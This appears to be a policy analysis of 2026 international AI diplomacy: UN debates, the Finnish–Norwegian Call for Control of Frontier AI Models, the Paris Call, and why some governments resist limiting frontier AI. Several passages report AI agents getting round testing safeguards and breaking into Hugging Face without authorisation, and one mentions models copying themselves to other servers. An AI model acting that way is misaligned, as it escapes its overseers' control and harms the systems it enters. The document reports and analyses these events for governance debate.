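Statements in the General Assembly are a broader but cruder measure. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Most of that rise must have causes other than concern about loss of control, since the 2022 debate took place before ChatGPT came out. According to the UN's summary, control, accountability and fair access were prominent themes, but "control" could mean control over weapons. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned the Assembly that AI could soon decide what happens on the battlefield, and Borenstein and Peltz wrote that a key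 question for most leaders was whether people or machines should make life-and-death decisions.

Guterres changed his emphasis more clearly than most governments did. In the 2025 debate, he applied the idea of human control to the use of force. Before the Assembly opened in 2026, he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and growing inequality as "three existential threats".

The Council soon returned to more familiar topics. Its new informal expert group on technology first met on 18 November 2026, and six days later the Council discussed AI and drones in war, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported. At that discussion, Guterres repeated that killer robots must have no place in the future. According to Kilani's *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, reminded members of the September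 session on loss of control, then spoke about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan, and the use of AI to design ballistic missiles.

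## What does the 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models ask, and who signed it?

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met to discuss frontier models, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal to governments and AI companies with 22 signatures, including their own. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is about a page long and not binding. Stubb and Støre released it in the General Assembly's opening week and addressed part of it to UN members, but it isn't a UN document. They therefore didn't need the consensus behind the Assembly's own AI resolutions, since a government that disliked the wording could decline to sign.

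The signatories treat the incidents of 2026 as established fact, writing that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without authorisation. They describe the danger more mildly, as "serious risks to safety and security", and never use "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic". They attribute the concern about the pace of development to scientists and executives, and they don't ask anyone to slow down. Støre came closer to asking for that in the press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where he said that development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it.

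### What the requests commit anyone to

The signatories also state the principle that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". "Must" is the firmest verb in the text, but the sentence doesn't specify who must ensure this. The requests are more specific about who should act.

| Who should act | Verbs | Request | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | "develop" | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation | Who makes the tests mandatory; which models count as frontier models |
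| Governments and regional organisations | "further develop and coordinate", "strengthen", "ensure" | Common standards; shared reporting of serious incidents; access to expertise and evaluation in all regions | Who reports to whom; who pays |
| UN member states | "build on", "explore" | Possibly an international institution for frontier AI | Its powers and members; the thresholds; any date |

The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" tests. A company can promise to test every model before release, but only a government can make the tests compulsory, and the leaders did not ask any government, including their own, to pass such a law. They also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks" but do not say who decides what is sufficient, so a company that gave an evaluator two days with a finished model could claim to have complied.

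The request also fits the incidents poorly. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so a duty to test before deployment would not have prevented the breach. Independent evaluators might have noticed that the closed test environments were weak, and a good safety protocol would cover the tests themselves. But the signatories ask for nothing specific about models that a company is still testing or uses only internally.

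Shared incident reporting is the Call's most practical item, and all four people who briefed the Security Council two days later wanted something similar. It would help a country in the position of Australia, which signed the Call, only if it required someone to warn the victim, and the text leaves that open.

The leaders used the weakest verb in the text, "explore", for their most ambitious idea, an institution that would set standards, "enable" verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. A government could meet that request just by taking part in discussions. Enabling verification is less than carrying out inspections, and convening states does not oblige them to decide anything. Stubb was firmer in the press release, where he encouraged UN members to take steps to ensure that international institutions with these abilities exist. Some leaders may have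 signed only because the text used the softer verb.

Even so, agreeing on thresholds in advance would fix the main weakness of Mozambique's 2023 idea, which was to adopt a treaty only once credible evidence of existential risk emerged. Governments would still have to choose the thresholds, and the ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 had failed to do so by the Paris summit.

### Access as a condition on safety

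In their sentence on risk, the leaders say governments, companies and society must supervise AI more closely "without widening the gap between countries" in who benefits from it. This makes access a condition that oversight has to meet, as the Assembly did in its first AI resolution in 2024.

The Call also uses its strongest verb for access. It asks governments and regional organisations to "ensure" that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, but nobody offered any money for this. The request is narrower than one for computing power or the models themselves, because it mainly gives a country the means to judge a model, which also serves safety.

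The wording may have helped persuade William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa to sign. It may also have reassured the United Arab Emirates, which in 2023 asked the Security Council for rules loose enough for emerging countries to innovate. These are guesses, since the leaders negotiated in private, and the two African governments' records don't clearly support them. Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which had little on access, while South Africa was not on the list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about access.

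If the wording was meant to attract many poorer countries, it didn't do so at the launch. It probably does more to protect the signatories from accusations of gatekeeping. A government that wants no limits could also cite it later to object to almost any strict rule, on the grounds that the rule widens the gap.

### Twenty countries, 21 or 22?

The table groups the launch signatories by region and by the World Bank's 2025 income classification.

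| Region | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway | None |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Spain | Moldova |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, United Arab Emirates | Türkiye |
| Central and Southeast Asia | Singapore | Kazakhstan |
| Africa | None | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America and Oceania | Australia, Canada | None |

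The call has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Fifteen of the countries are high-income and none are low-income. Finland supplied two signatures, from Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission.

Reports soon gave other figures. A day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission. The list has 21 names without von der Leyen, so Finland was probably counted twice, though another country could instead have joined overnight. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wrote of 22 countries when it published Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). It seems to have counted every signature as a country.

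Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the European Union's members. Eight of the 27 signed for themselves, and France, Italy, Poland and Sweden were among those that didn't. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, a slightly weaker commitment than a president's or prime minister's signature. The signatories included Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, which were elected members of the Security Council at the time, but none of its five permanent members.

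### The missing names

Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. South Korea did not sign either, nor did anyone from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. Brazil and Nigeria, which had both signed at Bletchley, were also absent.

Governments gave hardly any reasons for not signing. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* singled out France as the conspicuous absence among European countries and reported that the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. It also cautioned against treating a missing signature as opposition to the principle.

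France and Britain had less reason to sign because they had plans of their own. France was about to chair the Security Council's meeting on frontier models, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. India's absence fits the New Delhi declaration, in which the governments India hosted preferred voluntary measures led by industry. South Korea will co-chair the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI and may have wanted to look neutral. Brazil has tended to want such questions settled in the General Assembly. But Stubb and Støre may not have reached everyone, since half of their list came from northern Europe and the rest of the EU. Sweden, the only Nordic country that did not sign, had held a general election eight days earlier.

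The Call remained open to other leaders after its launch. The clearest later support from absent governments was indirect. In November, four of them signed a separate declaration in Paris that names the Call as part of its groundwork.

### Campaigners wanted limits

Groups that had pressed for limits on AI welcomed the appeal and asked for more. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the week's statements by world leaders inspiring. He then listed measures that he thought every country must enforce at once:

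- licences that companies would need both before developing a system and before releasing it;
- liability for companies, including criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems;
- the exclusion from national markets of companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

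Aguirre addressed these demands to individual countries. Stubb, Støre and their co-signatories had asked companies to bind themselves and UN members to explore an institution, but the Norwegian or Australian parliament could ban an unsafe product from its own market without waiting for the companies or the UN. The country would then lose access to the product, which may be why the text doesn't promise such a ban.

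His colleague Mark Brakel answered the appeal directly on 28 September. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he wanted companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. AI Safety Connect had made the same demand four days earlier in its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), together with two organisers of the 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. A year before, the two organisers had left scientists and diplomats to choose the limits. Now they named one themselves, which the 22 leaders don't mention.

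Sceptics can object that none of the 20 countries can control what a leading lab does inside its own laboratories, and that the two governments that could, those of the United States and China, were absent. President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Pause IA, a French group that wants a treaty to stop the AI race, aimed its protest at those two governments. According to Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, the group planned a march through Paris on 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one.

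This objection is strong against the idea of an institution that verifies what labs do, because it would be of little use if it could not inspect the main labs. It is weaker against common standards, because American companies want customers in Germany, Canada and Australia, and those governments can decide what their markets require. The appeal was also useful to later negotiators, who cited it within seven weeks.

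### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. They produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Unlike the September appeal, it has company signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took part, and both companies signed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

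The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups. The next morning, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and left out one of the companies, Japan's Sakana AI, without explanation.

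Early reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not signed were therefore correct for the first list but out of date a day later. Sierra Leone is the only low-income country that signed either text. Five of the nine governments had also signed the Call in September, but Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa had not joined them in Paris. The signing companies include Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face.

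The signatories are more explicit about the danger than the leaders were in September. They name the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and say they will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Free access to these results would be useful to countries that can't afford their own evaluators.

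The companies that develop frontier models made the most concrete promises:

- They will disclose what their models can do, along with their limitations and known risks.
- They will put in place ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. This covers the period that the September request on testing missed.
- They will support evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice.

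Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, including employees, to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Their commitments on other matters are weaker. They "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and one stated reason is to give AI companies legal certainty. They also "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. In September the leaders had gone further, proposing to explore creating an institution.

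The wording on verification seems to have needed last-minute changes. In the Canadian version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the one on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page add "verification" to that list. Neither contains a plan for who would verify what.

### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

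Stanciuc reported CeSIA's complaint about the Call and pointed out that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. The text supports the criticism, since it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, no penalty and no deadline.

Some of the firmer promises also commit companies to less than they first appear to. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. Companies must already comply with any binding standard, and the promise requires nothing where an authority has neither set nor recognised one. Companies will shut down operations "within their control", which excludes copies of an open model that other people have downloaded and a model that has copied itself to someone else's servers. They acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse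 harmful requests, but promise no particular measure against it.

The declaration's defenders can reasonably reply that two leading American labs have now signed disclosure and shutdown promises in front of foreign governments, while their own government stayed out. Journalists can compare those promises with what the companies do, and check whether the repository and the whistleblower channels appear. Some campaigners backed the text, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, although Bengio had asked the Security Council in September for licensing, which the declaration does not include. AI Safety Connect also backed it, having earlier joined CeSIA in demanding limits on recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect and CeSIA wanted the same things from governments but disagreed about whether the declaration was a useful step towards them.

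CeSIA is right about the current text. Companies that signed it can keep building what they were already building, as long as they describe the risks and keep a way to switch it off. The promises could have more force if governments made them conditions for selling AI in their countries, but none of the nine has said in the declaration that it will.

Some of them are also pursuing the subject in other forums. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, Norway and the United Kingdom agreed to work together on AI security and international governance in the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreement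 also covers computing power and defence.

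## Why do some governments resist slowing or controlling frontier AI?

The General Debate opened the day after the launch of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, and the speeches give some idea why many governments had not joined it. About two thirds of the speakers raised AI, more than raised climate change or human rights, according to SDGCounting and Kickert's *AI at UNGA* (2026). That count doesn't show how many wanted limits. Brazil and Spain urged restraint, while President Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

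Trump has frontier labs at home to protect, but several leaders without any labs also objected, either to limits themselves or to the way they expected others to impose them. A government may object because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, or because it accepts the danger but distrusts whoever would manage it. Better evidence might persuade a government that doubts the danger, but it would do little to persuade one that wants a share in the decisions.

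### Pakistan: who sets the pace?

Calls to slow frontier development grew during 2026, some of them from inside the industry. Diplomats call this "pacing", meaning deliberate slowing so that safety work can keep up. Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took up the idea at the Security Council's meeting on frontier models on 23 September. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued in four steps:

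- Humans must keep control at every stage of AI design and development, which includes limiting how fast AI's abilities grow and what kind of abilities they are.
- If a few countries set the pace while restrictions hold the rest back, existing gaps will widen, and a safety agenda could become a way to exclude countries from the technology.
- Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so "a handful of companies or capitals" cannot decide alone how to manage them.
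- Governments should therefore decide in open forums under the UN, with every state taking part.

The 22 leaders who signed the Call for Control did not ask anyone to slow down. Two days later, Dar asked for more than they had. He said that Pakistan took the calls for pacing seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

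Whether slowing frontier AI would widen the gaps between countries depends on the restrictions. A limit that stopped only the leading labs would help Pakistan, because followers could catch up. The danger of gatekeeping comes mostly from enforcement. Followers would suffer too if governments enforced a limit by rationing advanced chips, banning the release of open models or requiring licences that only rich companies can afford. A ceiling set below what OpenAI and Anthropic have already built would also preserve their lead if the two companies could keep their models, because everyone else would have to stay below it.

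The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other members gave up the right to have any. India and Pakistan never joined, and India has long called the treaty discriminatory. None of the leaders quoted here cited the treaty in September 2026, but an AI agreement that let the countries now ahead keep their lead and barred others from catching up would give both governments an argument they have used for decades.

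### India: every nation its own models

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the Assembly on 26 September that each nation has a right to shape its own AI "ecosystem", with its own models and ways of deploying them. His reasons had more to do with world politics than with technology (IANS, *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN*, 2026). He said the order built after 1945 is giving way to a multipolar world, in which countries should pay more attention to each other's interests, cultures and traditions. He also said that misuse of AI sharpens bias and weakens mutual respect. He therefore argued that each country should choose its own models according to its own priorities rather than follow a single path.

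Some governments have a practical reason to resist limits on frontier AI. SDGCounting and Kickert report that Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, objected at an event to Nigerian children having to rely on AI that doesn't know their languages. American companies have limited commercial reason to fix that, while the Indian and Nigerian governments have more reason to.

If every nation has an unconditional right to develop the models it wants, though, so do the United States and China, and Washington could cite Jaishankar's sentence to defend the labs that worry other countries. He probably didn't mean that. His stated concern was that countries should be able to serve their own goals, and India's models are far enough behind the leaders that a limit on the most capable ones would not affect them for some time. But he did not say whether the right covers even the most capable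 models.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued for both sovereignty and oversight. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and said countries must be able to audit the systems they use and not "depend on a handful of private actors". He also said that France intends to take part in the race to build frontier models.

### Nigeria and Argentina: refusing to be afraid

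In a statement delivered by Vice President Kashim Shettima on 24 September, Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." According to the text in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), Tinubu argued that whether an invention does good or harm depends on its users' purposes and judgement. An attacker can use a knife to kill and a surgeon can use one to save a life, and people can likewise use AI to wage war or to improve health care, schools and farming. He attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people.

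Comparing AI to a knife works for misuse, but it doesn't cover loss of control, because a knife has no goals and can't act on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without any person telling them to. Even for misuse, the comparison fails when one user can do enormous damage, which is why governments control explosives and dangerous pathogens more strictly than knives.

Tinubu countered his own argument a few paragraphs later in the speech, when he said that no nation can fully secure itself against dangers that persist beyond its borders, such as cyberattacks. He also rejected the "false choice between development and climate action". Nigeria accepts a target of net-zero emissions by 2060, on the understanding that rich countries provide finance and technology and that each country's burden reflects its historical responsibility. So his government doesn't object to global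 limits in principle, and it might accept limits on AI on similar terms.

The word "paranoia" seems to be aimed more at those who would make fear the starting point of policy than at regulation itself. Nigeria's other actions support this reading. It signed the summit texts at Bletchley and Seoul, which warned of severe harm, and it is drafting some of the more demanding national duties on AI providers. A year earlier, Tinubu's government had asked that AI stand for "Africa Included", according to the United Nations (2025).

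Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objects to regulation. He told the Assembly that government control over AI innovation would grant some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He said that prudence does not mean fear (Política Argentina's *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026)). He promised not to regulate in advance and to offer tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. He also said that Argentina has the critical minerals, energy and talent to compete at every stage of the industry (CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026)).

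The point about power is serious, because a body that can forbid a training run can also favour companies it has ties to, and governments do abuse licensing. But private companies already hold a great deal of this power. On the same stage, Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, warned that a few private actors now influence how billions of people work, communicate and get information. Leaving AI unregulated would not spread that power more widely.

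Milei's promises also work badly together. People who oppose rules in advance usually rely on courts to make companies pay after something goes wrong, as some critics of the UN panel's September brief wanted. Limited liability weakens that remedy because a company's owners can ordinarily lose only what they put in. A thinly funded company running many agents could therefore cause far more damage than it could pay for. Argentina was also debating a bill on "non-human corporations" at the time, which could make it even harder to find a person to hold responsible.

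### Barbados, Türkiye and South Africa: a say in the rules

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called AI "a technology that will affect every State" and concluded that every state must have the opportunity to shape the rules for it. She objected to a small group designing controls and presenting them to the rest, but not to control itself, since Barbados was about to co-host a summit on AI safety.

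President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye went further than the Call for Control, which his foreign minister had signed. He said a common legal framework was long overdue and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. South Africa, another signatory, wanted Africa to have "a stake in shaping the rules". Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked this to the continent's critical minerals and to processing more of them at home. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, feared dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere" but said national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026).

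These leaders resist some proposals for controlling AI because they want a different kind of control. Distrust can lead to a demand for more regulation, most clearly in the case of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil. He accused a handful of technology companies of promoting a race "with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, and said failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission.

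Mottley asked that every state have a chance to influence the text, although her sentence can be misread as a demand that every state consent. The UN can meet her request by inviting all its members to negotiate and letting a majority adopt the result. Requiring unanimity would give every state a veto, including the United States, which had already rejected global control, so a government that uses "consent" to mean unanimity is in effect asking for no agreement.

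### The fear of another divide

The most common complaint in these speeches was about the gap between rich and poor countries. Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, did not want today's digital divide to become "tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide", and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, used almost the same image and supported the UN's Global Dialogue and a fund for capacity-building. Jaishankar told a meeting of Global South countries that week that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026)).

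Malaysia's Hasan said the Global South should not merely host data centres, which use a lot of water, energy and land, while others make the decisions and earn most of the money. He wanted developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets".

Suminwa, like Lamola, mentioned minerals. Her country mines most of the world's cobalt, used in batteries and some electronic components, so she was describing a grievance but also a stronger bargaining position than most poor countries have.

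The divide argument supports requests for money, training and infrastructure. It is not by itself a reason to oppose slowing frontier AI, and none of these leaders is quoted as saying that it is. Slowing frontier AI would give Bangladesh more time to train people and adapt existing models. The argument becomes an objection to slowing only if limits on the most capable models also delay ordinary ones, or if rich governments use safety as a reason not to pay.

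### Doubt or distrust?

The table shows how the speakers described the danger and whose control they objected to. For Türkiye and South Africa, the position on the danger comes from their signatures on the Call for Control.

| State | Position on the danger | Whose control the speaker objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Prudence does not mean fear | Governments |
| Nigeria | Much of the anxiety reflects distrust between people | Nobody named |
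| India | Misuse sharpens bias and weakens mutual respect | Anyone who would set a single path for all |
| Pakistan | Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI | A few companies or capitals |
| Barbados | AI will affect every state | Any group that leaves states out |
| Türkiye | Serious risks to safety and security | Nobody named |
| South Africa | Serious risks to safety and security | Rule-makers that leave Africa out |

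Only Milei clearly doubts that AI is dangerous. Tinubu partly does, since he questioned the anxiety but also spoke of directing AI away from humanity's "destruction". Jaishankar acknowledged that technology had become a source of anxiety, but the harm he described was to respect between cultures, which limiting frontier models would hardly prevent. The other four governments accept that AI is dangerous, and any objections they raise are about who would be in charge.

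Jahangir and Hendrix describe Pakistan's position on slowing AI as a middle one. Pakistan firmly accepts that the danger is real. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that AI applications without meaningful human control should be prohibited (APP's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025)). He also warned against a "technological monopoly", so he had already made both halves of Dar's argument. In November 2026 Pakistan again asked the Council for guardrails and said that decisions on nuclear weapons must stay strictly under human control (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)).

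A sceptic could reply that a country hoping to catch up has every reason to acknowledge the risk but object to each practical remedy. Dar's preferred remedy, universal participation, is also the slowest. But Asif's prohibition would bind Pakistan's own armed forces, a real sacrifice for a state with a nuclear-armed rival next door. There is less evidence on frontier models. Dar's request that humans limit the speed of AI development was new, coming two months after the breach of Hugging Face, and nearly everything else Pakistan has told the Council about control concerned weapons.

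### What poorer states stand to lose

People who make the divide argument assume that the main danger for a poor country is missing out on AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) argues that the technology itself may hurt poorer countries most. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper almost two years before these speeches. Cecil Abungu, one of its two lead authors, coordinates the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety.

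They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They list weaknesses that many countries of the Global South share, including weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology and economies built on exporting the products of cheap labour. Highly capable AI could make each of these worse. It could lower incomes, make wars deadlier, help repressive rulers stay in power, expose people to manipulation and push local cultures further aside. A sixth danger is that developers fail to make such systems act on human values, which could cause loss of life "up to human extinction".

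The economic argument is the most detailed. Many poorer countries earn export income from low-cost labour. When AI can do telemarketing or routine computer work, companies in rich countries may automate those jobs at home instead of sending them abroad. If robots improve as well, the same could happen to factory jobs. Poorer countries would then lose export income, while most of the productivity gains would go to the countries that own the technology.

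A country can have excellent access to AI models and still lose its call centres to them, which is awkward for governments that put access first. Training and cheap computing power would help the country adapt, but would not restore the advantage that low wages gave it.

Abungu and colleagues also question whether faster access is always better. The share of people in Myanmar using the internet rose from under one percent when the country reopened in 2011 to about 44 percent by 2020. People gained information and new ways to earn a living, but others used the same platforms to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. Abungu and colleagues don't conclude that Myanmar should have stayed offline, but they think a technology's effects depend on the society it reaches. They therefore think poorer states should try to influence how companies develop highly capable AI, not just how people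 use it later.

Their case has weak points. Much of it depends on forecasts about jobs that economists still dispute, and AI could also help poor countries with problems they have failed to solve for decades. SDGCounting and Kickert report that Togo used satellite images and machine learning to improve its cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic and found the process about 42 percent more effective. But Togo used tools that existed well before today's frontier models, so limiting frontier AI would not have taken them away. The claim that the Global South has most to lose also fits extinction poorly, because extinction would kill everyone, though countries have unequal say in the decision and unequal shares of the expected profit.

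That inequality brings us back to the argument from consent, which speakers in the Security Council had hardly used. It holds that people whom a few companies put in danger should have a say. Mottley, Lamola and Dar applied this principle to the rules for AI, but it applies just as well to building the technology. If no small group may decide how to control frontier AI for the whole world, it's hard to see why a smaller group may decide to build it. States that refuse an agreement because too few of them wrote it leave the decision to companies that consulted even fewer states.

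Supporters of the labs can answer that countries impose risks on each other all the time, and that nobody could build anything if every state had to approve. That is a fair reply for ordinary risks, such as air pollution from a power station, but a much weaker one for harm that nobody could repair or compensate for. Dar came close to this objection when he said that everyone would bear the risks, but he used the point to claim a share in managing them, not to ask whether the companies should be taking them.

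### Which objections could an agreement meet?

An agreement could largely address Dar's worry about gatekeeping. Its limits would have to apply to the leading labs first and to everyone else on the same terms, with no exemption for models already above the limit. Countries below the limit could be guaranteed access to models at the limit, evaluation results and warnings about incidents. Some gatekeeping would remain, because somebody has to decide who may use a model that can help build a biological weapon. The drafters should acknowledge this in the agreement and give poorer states seats on the body that decides.

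An agreement could also satisfy India's position if the right to national models does not extend to the most dangerous capabilities. India could then still build nearly everything it is building now. If Jaishankar meant an unlimited right, no agreement could accommodate him.

Tinubu's concerns look like the easiest to meet, since his own climate policy sets out the terms of a bargain in which a government accepts limits in return for funding. Funding is the hard part, because rich countries have been slow to finance AI capacity-building, and a government that has waited years for climate finance will want to see funds before it accepts a limit on AI.

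No agreement to prevent an irreversible harm could satisfy Milei, because it would have to act before the harm and he rejects regulation in advance. Negotiators could limit the rules to a few very large developers, but the rules would still apply in advance. Argentina could stay out, and today that would matter little. It would matter more if companies moved their training there to escape the rules, and Milei has said he wants Argentina to be the most competitive place in the world to develop AI.

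Mottley's condition is formally easy to meet, but meeting it takes a long time. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have lasted twelve years, partly because they run by consensus. A negotiation open to every state but decided by majority vote would be faster, though it would still take years and would bind only the states that joined. A small group of states could write the first limits sooner and invite the others afterwards. That is close to what Dar warned against, and he would have reason to object unless the states that joined later could still change the text.

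## Which coalitions have formed, and do they overlap?

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai of an AI organisation that China had proposed and will host. Two months later, he warned the Security Council about gatekeeping in AI. The two acts are consistent, since any state may join the organisation, but a diplomat who knew of only one would probably not have predicted the other.

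States without frontier labs joined several groups in 2026, including the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Center on International Cooperation distinguishes coalitions of like-minded states from the UN's universal processes and from the US-China deal on AI incidents. If the coalitions were fixed camps, a state's membership in one would predict its membership in the others.

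### Twenty states compared

The table shows which of four texts each of twenty middle powers signed. The Seoul column uses the signatory list in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The WAICO column uses the 37 members that had signed by the end of July 2026, as listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European standards office in China. The table omits Resolution 78/311, the Chinese-led text on capacity-building, because sponsoring it is weak evidence of which camp a state belongs to. Its 143 sponsors included the United States.

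The last column gives one step on military AI for each state named in the votes and press reports. A dash means that the state isn't named there, not that it refused.

| State | Seoul statement on severe risks, 2024 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 | WAICO, 2026 | Call for Control, 2026 | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Signed the A Coruña summit text, 2026 |
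| Ireland | No | Yes | No | Yes | Wanted a weapons treaty within a year, 2026 |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Co-led the resolution on military AI, 2025 |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | No | No | Sponsored the autonomous weapons resolution, 2025 |
| Türkiye | Yes | No | No | Yes | Abstained on autonomous weapons, 2025 |
| Argentina | No | No | No | No | Voted against the nuclear command resolution, 2025 |
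| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes | No | Wanted a weapons treaty within a year, 2026 |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Signed the A Coruña summit text, 2026 |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | No | No | Joined the regional call for a weapons treaty, 2023 |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Co-hosted the Seoul summit on military AI, 2024 |
| Nigeria | Yes | No | No | No | Joined the regional call for a weapons treaty, 2024 |
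| South Africa | No | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No | Voted against the first autonomous weapons resolution, 2023 |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | No | Wanted weapons rules made in the Geneva talks, 2023 |
| Kazakhstan | No | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Pakistan | No | No | Yes | No | Asked for a ban on AI uses without human control, 2025 |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Co-hosted the Seoul summit on military AI, 2024 |
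| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | No | Signed the A Coruña summit text, 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – |

These twenty states show at least eleven of the sixteen possible combinations of signing or not signing the four texts. Only two combinations are common. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the Emirates signed everything except the WAICO agreement. Chile, India, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland signed only the two summit texts. Members of the second group disagree about weapons, since Switzerland and Chile have worked for a treaty that India tried to stop at the first vote.

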